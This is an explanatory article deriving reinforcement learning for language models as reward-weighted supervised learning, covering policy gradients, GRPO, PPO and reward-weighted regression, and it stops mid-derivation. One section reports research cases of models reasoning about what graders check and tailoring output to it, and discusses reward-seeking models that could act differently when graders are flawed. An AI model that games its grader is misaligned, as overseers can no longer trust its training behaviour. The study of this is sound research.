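# Reinforcement learning as reweighted supervised learning on a model's own samples, and what this implies about reward-seeking

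## Samples, rewards and the two ways of training on them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. This further training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

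Many reinforcement learning methods for language models amount to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted according to its score. The formulas for reinforcement learning and supervised learning are therefore similar here, although textbooks usually treat the two as separate subjects. This similarity bears on a dispute about what rewards do to a model. Some people expect a model trained this way to pursue reward, while others expect it only to have picked up the habits that happened to earn reward.

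### A language model as a policy

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until a token comes up that ends the response. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. If $x$ is the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, often billions of them), then

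$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For language models, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), treats each token as an action and the text before it as the situation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many implementations treat the whole response as a single action instead. This second view is simpler and fits common practice, in which, according to Lambert, a complete episode is one prompt and one response, and the reward covers the whole response. On this view, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

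A *sample*, or rollout, is one complete response drawn from the policy. Two samples for the same prompt will usually differ.

The probability of any particular response is tiny. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives the example of a nine-token sentence drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If every token were equally likely, the sentence would have a probability of about $2.84 \times 10^{-41}$. Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum and gives a more manageable number, here about −93. A response's *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. It is never above zero, and it is closer to zero for more likely responses. Equal steps in log-likelihood correspond to equal *ratios* of probability, so doubling the probability adds 0.69 whether it rises from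 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.45 to 0.90.

### Training on given answers

Supervised fine-tuning looks for parameters that make the supplied answers as likely as possible. With example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of prompts and answers, the quantity to raise is the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the examples. The method for raising it is gradient ascent. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves every parameter a little way in the direction of its entry:

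$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. (Papers often write this as descent on a loss, the negative log-likelihood. The sign flips and nothing else changes.)

A small enough training step makes the supplied answer slightly more probable. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the other responses together lose exactly what it gained. It is harder to predict which of them lose, because the same parameters produce every response to every prompt, and a step on one example changes the others' probabilities too. Training generalizes because of this sharing, but a formula about a single prompt therefore omits much of what the model has learned.

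Every example in this scheme has a *weight* of one, so its gradient is not scaled. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original training on general text, the later training on more carefully chosen text, and supervised fine-tuning all maximize the same objective, log-likelihood, on different data.

The drawback of imitation is that somebody must already have good answers. *Policy Gradients*, a 2026 set of Stanford lecture slides, notes that a learner trained this way cannot outperform the demonstrator.

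### Training on graded samples

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write a good answer, as long as a *grader* can recognize one. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. It assigns each sample a number called the *reward*, written $r(x, y)$, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else.

Graders have changed with the training recipes. According to Lambert, the standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT used a reward model, a network that developers first trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, added a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts with rewards that a program could verify. DeepSeek then built its R1 model around a much larger stage of the same kind, and developers have since kept increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

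Training aims to raise the expected reward, the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,].$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the inner average is the *pass rate*, the probability that the grader accepts a sample for that prompt. The main difference from the supervised objective, shown in the subscript, is that the responses come from $\pi_\theta$ itself instead of a fixed dataset. Every change to the parameters therefore also changes the data.

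Researchers have published a great many algorithms for raising $J$ or something near it. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce those for language models to one loop of four steps:

1. Sample some prompts from a collection.
2. Generate a set of responses to each prompt with the current model.
3. Grade the responses.
4. Fine-tune the model on the prompts, responses and grades together.

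The loop then repeats, with the updated model writing the next batch of responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, calls that the most important fact about the loop.

A current example is the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team ran the loop separately in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In each, the model acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the update reinforced whatever succeeded. The team then merged the five resulting models into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the final model carries the effects of both ways of training.

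Reward training in this form works on responses that the policy already gives some probability to. Davis and Recht observe that if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the fourth step will help, because there is no success to reinforce.

The algorithms differ in the fourth step, which turns rewards into weights. These weights multiply the gradients of the samples' log-likelihoods. The sign of a weight matters most because, as Lambert explains, a positive weight makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic policy gradient, the simplest of the algorithms, the weight is the reward itself.

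### Whose samples?

Training is *on-policy* when the samples come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from any other source, such as human experts, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Off-policy data can include behavior that the model would not yet produce reliably by itself. On-policy training corrects the model in the situations its own choices lead to, including its mistakes. This distinction differs from the older one between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed or grows during training.

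Strictly speaking, samples are on-policy only until the next parameter update, after which they belong to an older policy. The Stanford slides therefore conclude that the basic policy gradient needs fresh data after every update. Waiting for that data is impractical for most large training runs. In the system that Song and colleagues built, one process generates responses from a recent copy of the model while another trains, and the copy is updated at intervals. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a reasoning model, was trained with a system that sends new parameters to the generating machines without pausing them, which keeps the samples nearly on-policy. According to *Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's book, people who tune models on preferences often use the term more loosely, calling data on-policy if it came from the checkpoint they started with, however far the model has moved since. The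 derivations that link reward training to supervised learning require data that is on-policy in the strict sense, or else a correction for the mismatch.

On-policy data and rewards are separate ingredients of training, and either can be used without the other. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a model to shorten its reasoning without making it less accurate. Fine-tuning on data continually resampled from the current policy shortened responses quickly and preserved accuracy. An off-policy variant with fixed data shortened them only modestly and lost much of its accuracy. Both used the same supervised objective, with no reward term. The comparison covers a single task, and the model could presumably solve most of the problems beforehand, but the result suggests that some of what people credit to reinforcement learning comes from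 training on fresh samples.

### One prompt and three responses

A real policy spreads its probability over more responses than anyone could list. Three are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Suppose that the prompt asks for a short program and the grader runs a set of tests that the model cannot see. Before training, the policy looks like this:

| Response | What happens in it | Probability | Log-likelihood | Reward |
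|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails the task | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| B | Solves the task directly | 0.45 | −0.80 | 1 |
| C | First reasons about what the grader checks, then solves the task | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1 |

The pass rate is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which is also the expected reward. A batch of eight samples will typically contain about four of A, three or four of B, and none of C. The chance that C appears at least once is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34 percent. An update can only put weight on responses in the batch, so C receives no direct reinforcement in roughly two batches out of three, however high its reward.

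C solves the task without cheating. Its program works as well as B's, and may be identical line for line, so the grader gives both a 1. They differ only in the reasoning before the program, which doesn't affect the reward.

Responses like C do occur, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, speculated about what a hypothetical grader probably checks and tailored their output to it. In the same model, a monitor that reads internal activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues themselves examined two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and found explicit reasoning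 about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. They designed those tests to probe for reward-seeking, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower. The 0.05 in the table is an invented number that these figures don't establish, but a small probability for C is reasonable to assume.

It is much less clear what we can infer from C about the policy that produced it. A model might write such reasoning because it chooses its behavior based on what it believes will earn reward, which is roughly what *reward-seeking* means. It might also write it out of habit, like a student who writes "the examiner will want to see the working" but would have shown the working anyway.

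### Two questions

Several sources liken reward training to weighted supervised learning. The Stanford slides describe the policy gradient as the imitation gradient "weighted by reward". Davis and Recht write that most reinforcement learning on language models "looks like supervised learning", except that the model being trained generated the outputs. Song and colleagues go further and argue that the separation between the two is not fundamental, at least for what they call suitable objectives. How much that qualification limits their claim depends on the algorithm, since algorithms differ in what they weight, whose samples they use and whether they ever lower a response's probability.

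Even if the likeness held, it would not show that reward plays no part in the model's motives. Imitating response B teaches a model to solve tasks, but imitating response C also teaches it something about graders. Good behavior in training doesn't settle the question either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out three rival predictions, on which powerful AI systems would pursue reward for its own sake, follow a patchwork of patterns that reward has reinforced, or hold some almost arbitrary long-term goal. The same argument supports all three, because a system with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning selects for.

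People care about the answer because a model that pursues reward and a model with good habits can look the same in training but behave very differently afterwards, when the grader is faulty or absent. Højmark and colleagues stress that the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that a capable reward-seeker would have reason to find new ways of getting what it wants, while a model with only habits tuned to the training tasks probably would not.

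## The policy gradient as a weighted log-likelihood update

Expected reward is awkward to differentiate because the reward doesn't contain the model's parameters. For example, a grader might run tests on a program and return a 0 or a 1. Adjusting the parameters changes how often the policy writes that program, but not the program's score. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived a usable gradient. The paper covers small networks whose units produce random outputs, but the same derivation works for a language model.

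### From expected reward to weighted log-likelihood

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The expected reward is a sum over every possible response, and only the probabilities in it depend on $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y).$$

The second sum is correct but no use as it stands. It has far too many terms to compute, and it isn't an average, so samples can't estimate it. The remedy is the rule for differentiating a logarithm:

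$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,].$$

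Every term now has the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$, so the sum is an average over the policy's own samples. To estimate it, a program draws some responses, grades them, multiplies each response's log-likelihood gradient by its reward, and takes the mean. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, although a single batch can be far off. The grader affects the calculation only through the number it returns.

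With the prompts put back, the gradients for supervised fine-tuning and for expected reward are

$$\text{supervised:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{dataset}}\,[\,1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

$$\text{policy gradient:} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

The two updates differ only in the weight and in where the responses come from. If rewards are 0 or 1, one policy-gradient step is a supervised step on the correct samples in the batch, multiplied by the fraction of samples that were correct.

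The similarity to supervised learning is clearest in the smallest case Williams works out, a single unit that outputs $y = 1$ with probability $p$ and $y = 0$ otherwise. The update changes the weight on input $x_j$ in proportion to $r\,(y - p)\,x_j$, where $r$ is the reward. Without $r$, this is the standard supervised update for logistic regression, with $y$ as the correct label. Here $y$ is instead the unit's own random output, and the reward scales the update.

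Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202*, which documents a commercial training service, runs supervised and reinforcement learning through the same function. The user gives each token in a supervised example a weight, 0 on the prompt and 1 on the answer. For a reinforcement learning example, the user supplies a number for how good the sample was and the log-probabilities its tokens had when the model produced them.

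A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-likelihoods, so the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token. In response C from the earlier example, the sentences about what the grader checks therefore receive the same weight as the program that passed the tests. Williams remarked that the sequence version of the method spreads credit or blame uniformly over all earlier steps, and gave this as a reason it is slow.

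### Baselines

Williams's rule also subtracts a *baseline* $b$ from the reward, so the weight becomes $r - b$. The rule's name, REINFORCE, stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is $r - b$, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-likelihood.

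Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient as it was. The log identity, used backwards, shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof takes $b$ outside the sum over responses, so $b$ may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response.

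A natural choice for $b$ is $V$, the policy's expected reward on that prompt. The weight $r - V$ is then called the *advantage*. With rewards of 0 and 1, $V$ is the pass rate, so correct samples get positive weights and incorrect ones get negative weights, unless the policy always passes or always fails, in which case every weight is zero.

Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same expected update direction as rewards of 1 and 0, even though a negative weight looks like a punishment that supervised learning lacks. If $r$ is the 0/1 reward, the ±1 reward is $2(r - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which amounts to subtracting a baseline of one half and doubling the learning rate. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes training with the ±1 rewards as fine-tuning on the positive samples and unlearning the negative ones. Negative weights do, however, have effects of their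 own in real runs, which use finite batches and take many steps.

In practice, a baseline is used to reduce noise in the updates. Williams describes a unit that chooses between two outputs, both of which earn a positive reward. Without a baseline, every update reinforces whichever output was chosen, so the unit follows a biased random walk and can end up always choosing the worse output. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update favors the better output. Williams's theorem doesn't establish which baseline is best, but Williams recommended one that tracks recent rewards, based on simulations.

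### One step on the three responses

In the earlier programming prompt, A fails, B solves the task directly, and C reasons about the grader first. A policy over these responses can learn if each one has its own adjustable score, or *logit*, $z$. The probability $p_k$ of response $k$ is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z}$ over all three. The gradient of the log-likelihood of response $k$ is $1 - p_k$ with respect to its own score and $-p_j$ with respect to the score of each other response $j$.

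| Response drawn | Chance | Gradient on the scores of A, B, C | Weight without baseline | Weight with baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | +0.50, −0.45, −0.05 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.45 | −0.50, +0.55, −0.05 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.50, −0.45, +0.95 | 1 | +0.5 |

Multiply each row's gradient by its chance and by either weight, then add the rows. Both columns of weights give −0.25 for A, +0.225 for B and +0.025 for C. In general, the expected gradient on score $k$ is

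$$p_k\,(r_k - V),$$

with $V = 0.50$ here. The baseline doesn't change this average, but it cuts the variance of an estimate from a single sample, summed over the three scores, from 0.204 to 0.023.

A step of size 1 adds these numbers to the scores. The probabilities change to about 0.388 for A, 0.561 for B and 0.051 for C, and the pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.61. B and C earn the same reward and carry the same weight per sample, but B comes up nine times as often, so its score rises nine times as much. B was 9 times as probable as C before the step and is 11 times as probable after it.

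A second step, computed from the new probabilities, gives 0.290, 0.661 and 0.049. C's probability is now lower than at the start, even though every sample of C earned full reward. C's score rose, but B's rose faster, and the probabilities must sum to one.

So this update reinforces equally rewarded responses unequally, favoring whichever is already more common. The arithmetic doesn't depend on C containing thoughts about a grader. If C had started at 0.45 and B at 0.05, reasoning about the grader would have displaced the direct solution in the same way. The numbers do depend on assuming separate scores and using the exact average gradient. In a real network, B and C share parameters, so reinforcing one probably helps the other somewhat, particularly if their programs are nearly identical.

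### Advantages from a group of samples

In practice nobody knows $V$ and it has to come from an estimate. One option is to train a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which Shao and colleagues trained a model for mathematical problems, avoids that expense with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

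$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in response $i$ gets the weight $\hat{A}_i$. If four out of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight have the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

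The group mean includes the sample's own reward, which breaks the condition that a baseline must not depend on the response. Lambert shows that multiplying the difference from the group mean by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the difference from the average of the other samples, which is a valid baseline. Including the sample's own reward is therefore harmless, since it makes the expected gradient slightly smaller without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts, and Davis and Recht derive which function of the pass rate training maximizes as a result.

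If a group of eight has four A's, four B's and no C's, a step of size 1 with these weights lowers A's score by 0.5, raises B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability still drops, from 0.050 to 0.046.

### After the first step on a batch

Programs for training networks usually work from a function and compute its gradient automatically. For the policy gradient, the programmer supplies a *surrogate*, the average of reward times log-likelihood over samples from the policy that drew the batch, here $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

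$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\,[\,r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\,].$$

This surrogate has the same form as a weighted supervised objective. Its gradient is $\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, whereas the gradient of expected reward has $\pi_\theta(y)$ in place of $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. The two gradients are guaranteed to match only when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$, which is the case before the first update on the batch. Even then, the two objectives have different values. In the three-response example, the expected reward is 0.50 and the surrogate is −0.51.

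OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a tutorial on programming these methods, warns that after the first step the surrogate is no longer connected to performance. In the example, with the baseline of 0.5, the surrogate is $-0.25 \log \pi(A) + 0.225 \log \pi(B) + 0.025 \log \pi(C)$, which starts at −0.08. Suppose that repeated steps on the same data reduce the probability of A to $10^{-12}$ and the probabilities of B and C to 0.01 each, and that the remaining 0.98 goes to a fourth response that also fails the tests. The surrogate rises to 5.8, while the pass rate falls from 50 percent to 2 percent.

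The usual alternative to drawing new samples after every step is to multiply each weight by the *probability ratio* $\rho(\theta) = \pi_\theta(y) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. The expected value of $\rho(\theta)\, r(y)$ under the old policy equals the new policy's expected reward, provided that the old policy gives some probability to every response the new one can produce. The gradient of this corrected surrogate is the average of $\rho(\theta)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which is still a weighted log-likelihood gradient, but with weights that change as the policy changes. The estimate becomes noisier as the two policies diverge, because a few samples with very large ratios can dominate it.

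Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, deals with large ratios by clipping. For each action with estimated advantage $\hat{A}$, it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the expression stops growing once the action has become 20 percent more likely than under the old policy. When the advantage is negative, it stops growing once the action is 20 percent less likely. Past those points the sample's gradient is zero. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction instead, the minimum keeps the unclipped term and the gradient keeps pulling it back.

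For language models, the ratio usually applies to single tokens. It corrects for changes in how likely the policy is to choose a token given the preceding text, but not for changes in how often the policy produces that preceding text. PPO's weights are therefore approximate even before clipping.

Clipping also doesn't limit how far the policy moves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it limits the surrogate's incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself. In the worked example, with whole responses as actions, the ratios after the first step of size 1 are 0.78 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.02 for C, so A and B are already outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If training reused the same batch, samples of A and B would contribute no gradient, and only C, if the batch contained it, would still be reinforced.

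Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping matters on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The ratio alone averaged −0.39, worse than random, largely because of a very bad result on one task. Clipping at 0.2 raised the average to 0.82. The plain log-likelihood surrogate, reused for several steps, did about as badly as the unclipped ratio or worse. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the scores don't carry over to language models, but the same mismatch arises there.

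Clipping improves stability, but *Off-Policy RL* (2025), a technical essay, explains that it also biases the gradient, so even unlimited samples would give a wrong estimate. The essay also describes a variant that caps the ratio but keeps it as a multiplier on the log-likelihood gradient, so clipped samples still contribute to the update. This variant is supervised learning on the old policy's samples with capped, signed weights.

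### One formula for several methods

*DeepSeekMath* puts all of this into a single expression. In the notation used here, it writes the gradient of each training method as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} GC(x, y, t)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the data, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and the *gradient coefficient* $GC$ is the weight. A method is then a choice of data source and coefficient.

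| Method | Where the responses come from | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A dataset that people selected | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model as it was before this training | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current policy | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs from the model as it was before this training | $\sigma(-m)$ for the preferred response, $-\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one |
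| PPO | The current policy | $\hat{A}_t$, the estimated advantage of the token |
| GRPO | Groups from the current policy | $\hat{A}_i + \beta\left(\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$ |

In the row for DPO, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, so the weights shrink as $m$ grows. The paper writes this coefficient with single-token ratios, but differentiating the paper's own objective gives a margin over the two whole responses, along with a constant factor that the paper omits.

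The second term for GRPO comes from a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and doesn't depend on the reward. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, a token that has become half as likely as under the reference policy gets 0.04 added to its weight, and one that has become a tenth as likely gets 0.36.

The table's coefficients for PPO and GRPO are exact only for the first update on each batch, when every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, but according to Lambert one to four are common. Lambert traces the formula's division by $|y|$ to common practice in implementations; it isn't part of the policy gradient. This division gives each token of a long response less weight than a token of a short one with the same reward.

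Shao and colleagues also compared several of these methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Early in training, rejection sampling from the current policy did about as well as rejection sampling from the original model, but it did clearly better as the two models diverged. Both methods used the same coefficients, so the gain came from the source of the samples. GRPO did better still, which the paper attributes to weights that vary in size and can be negative. That comparison is less controlled, because GRPO used rewards from a trained reward model while rejection sampling used a rule that checked the answer.

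## Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

A policy-gradient step uses its batch of samples for one small update, after which the samples come from an older policy. Weighted regression makes more use of each batch by treating the graded samples as a supervised dataset and fitting a new policy to it, to the best possible fit if needed. In *reward-weighted regression* (RWR), each sample's weight is its reward or an increasing function of its reward.

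A full fit can move the policy far from the samples it was fitted to, which is the situation in which the log-likelihood surrogate failed earlier. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, found that large moves are safe in some circumstances. They proved that a procedure Hinton had proposed in 1989 increases the average reward even when it changes the parameters a great deal at once. The proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables.

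### Reward as an unnormalized probability

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized this approach in order to train robot arms. Their starting point is that positive rewards behave like probabilities that nobody has yet scaled to sum to one. Imagine that each response $y$ leads to an event called success, with a probability proportional to $r(y)$. The expected reward is then the overall probability of success, up to a constant, and Bayes' rule gives the distribution of responses among the successes:

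$$p(y \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y')\, r(y')}.$$

EM alternates between computing this distribution under the current policy and fitting a new policy to it by maximum likelihood. In practice the samples already come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the first step only divides each reward by the batch total. The second step is supervised learning with these normalized rewards as weights.

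Peters and Schaal's policies added random noise to a linear function of the robot's state, so the second step was a weighted linear regression, which has an exact solution. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours of practice, using motor commands almost identical to the optimal ones. An arm with seven joints practiced for about six hours and tracked nearly as well, though its commands were further from optimal.

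### A lower bound on expected reward

The guarantee of improvement comes from a single inequality, which Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply to language models. For every positive number $x$,

$$x \ge 1 + \log x,$$

with equality only at $x = 1$. Let $x$ be the probability ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, also known as the importance weight. Multiply both sides by $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)$, which is never negative if the rewards aren't, and add up over responses:

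$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)}_{L(\theta)} \;+\; C.$$

The constant $C$ collects the terms without $\theta$, and $L$ is the surrogate from the previous section. The two sides are equal when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$. Any new policy that scores higher on $L$ therefore satisfies

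$$J(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\theta_{\text{new}}) + C \;>\; L(\theta_{\text{old}}) + C \;=\; J(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

This argument holds however far the new policy moves from the old one. It also holds for a neural network, and for a fit that stops before converging, as long as $L$ has increased. But it assumes the exact average over the old policy's responses, which a finite batch only estimates.

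The surrogate's earlier failure is consistent with this guarantee, because the baseline of 0.5 gave the failing response A a negative weight, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Without the baseline, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the same bad policy lowers the surrogate from −0.51 to −2.30, so a fit would avoid it. Subtracting a baseline is harmless for one gradient step but removes the guarantee for larger changes to the policy.

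The bound gets looser as the policy moves. For each response the gap is proportional to $x - 1 - \log x$, which is 0.31 when a response has doubled in probability and 1.40 when it has fallen to a tenth. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each weight by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $q$ is a distribution close to the current policy. The bound is then exact at $q$ instead of at the old policy, but the weights become noisier, so they clip or smooth them. RWR avoids the problem differently, by drawing fresh samples each round. (With rewards of 0 and 1, maximizing the bound is the same as fine-tuning on the correct samples alone.)

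### The finished fit

Suppose that the new policy can be any distribution at all, and let $V$ be the old policy's expected reward on the prompt. The numbers $f(y) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)/V$ sum to one, so they form a probability distribution, and the surrogate is $V \sum_y f(y) \log \pi(y)$. An average log-likelihood under $f$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $f$. The best fit is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, \frac{r(y)}{V},$$

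which is the Bayes' rule formula again. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove the version for tasks with many steps:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q(s, a)}{V(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the old policy, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over that policy's actions.

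For a language model it makes no difference whether the actions are tokens or whole responses. If the only reward comes at the end, the $Q$ of a token equals the $V$ of the text up to and including that token. The factors $Q/V$ along a response therefore multiply to $r(y)/V$, where $V$ is the value of the prompt.

In the programming example, where only A fails, the three responses start at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and $V$ is 0.50. A full fit multiplies A by 0 and the other two by 2, which gives 0, 0.90 and 0.10. B was nine times as likely as C before the fit and still is afterwards. The general rule is

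$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(C)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(C)} \times \frac{r(B)}{r(C)},$$

so *a full fit leaves the ratio between equally rewarded responses unchanged*. A policy-gradient step of size 1 on the same numbers raised that ratio from 9 to 11. Further rounds of RWR change nothing here, because every remaining response earns the same reward.

This holds for exact averages. But most batches of eight contain no C, and a full fit to such a batch sets C's probability to zero. C's probability stays at zero in later rounds, because the formula multiplies old probabilities and the old policy will never sample C again. With small batches, chance can therefore eliminate a rare response even if the grader scores it as highly as any other.

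### Improvement and convergence

The closed form also shows how much a round gains. For a single prompt, the new expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\, r(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{V}, \qquad \text{a gain of} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2] - V^2}{V} = \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{V},$$

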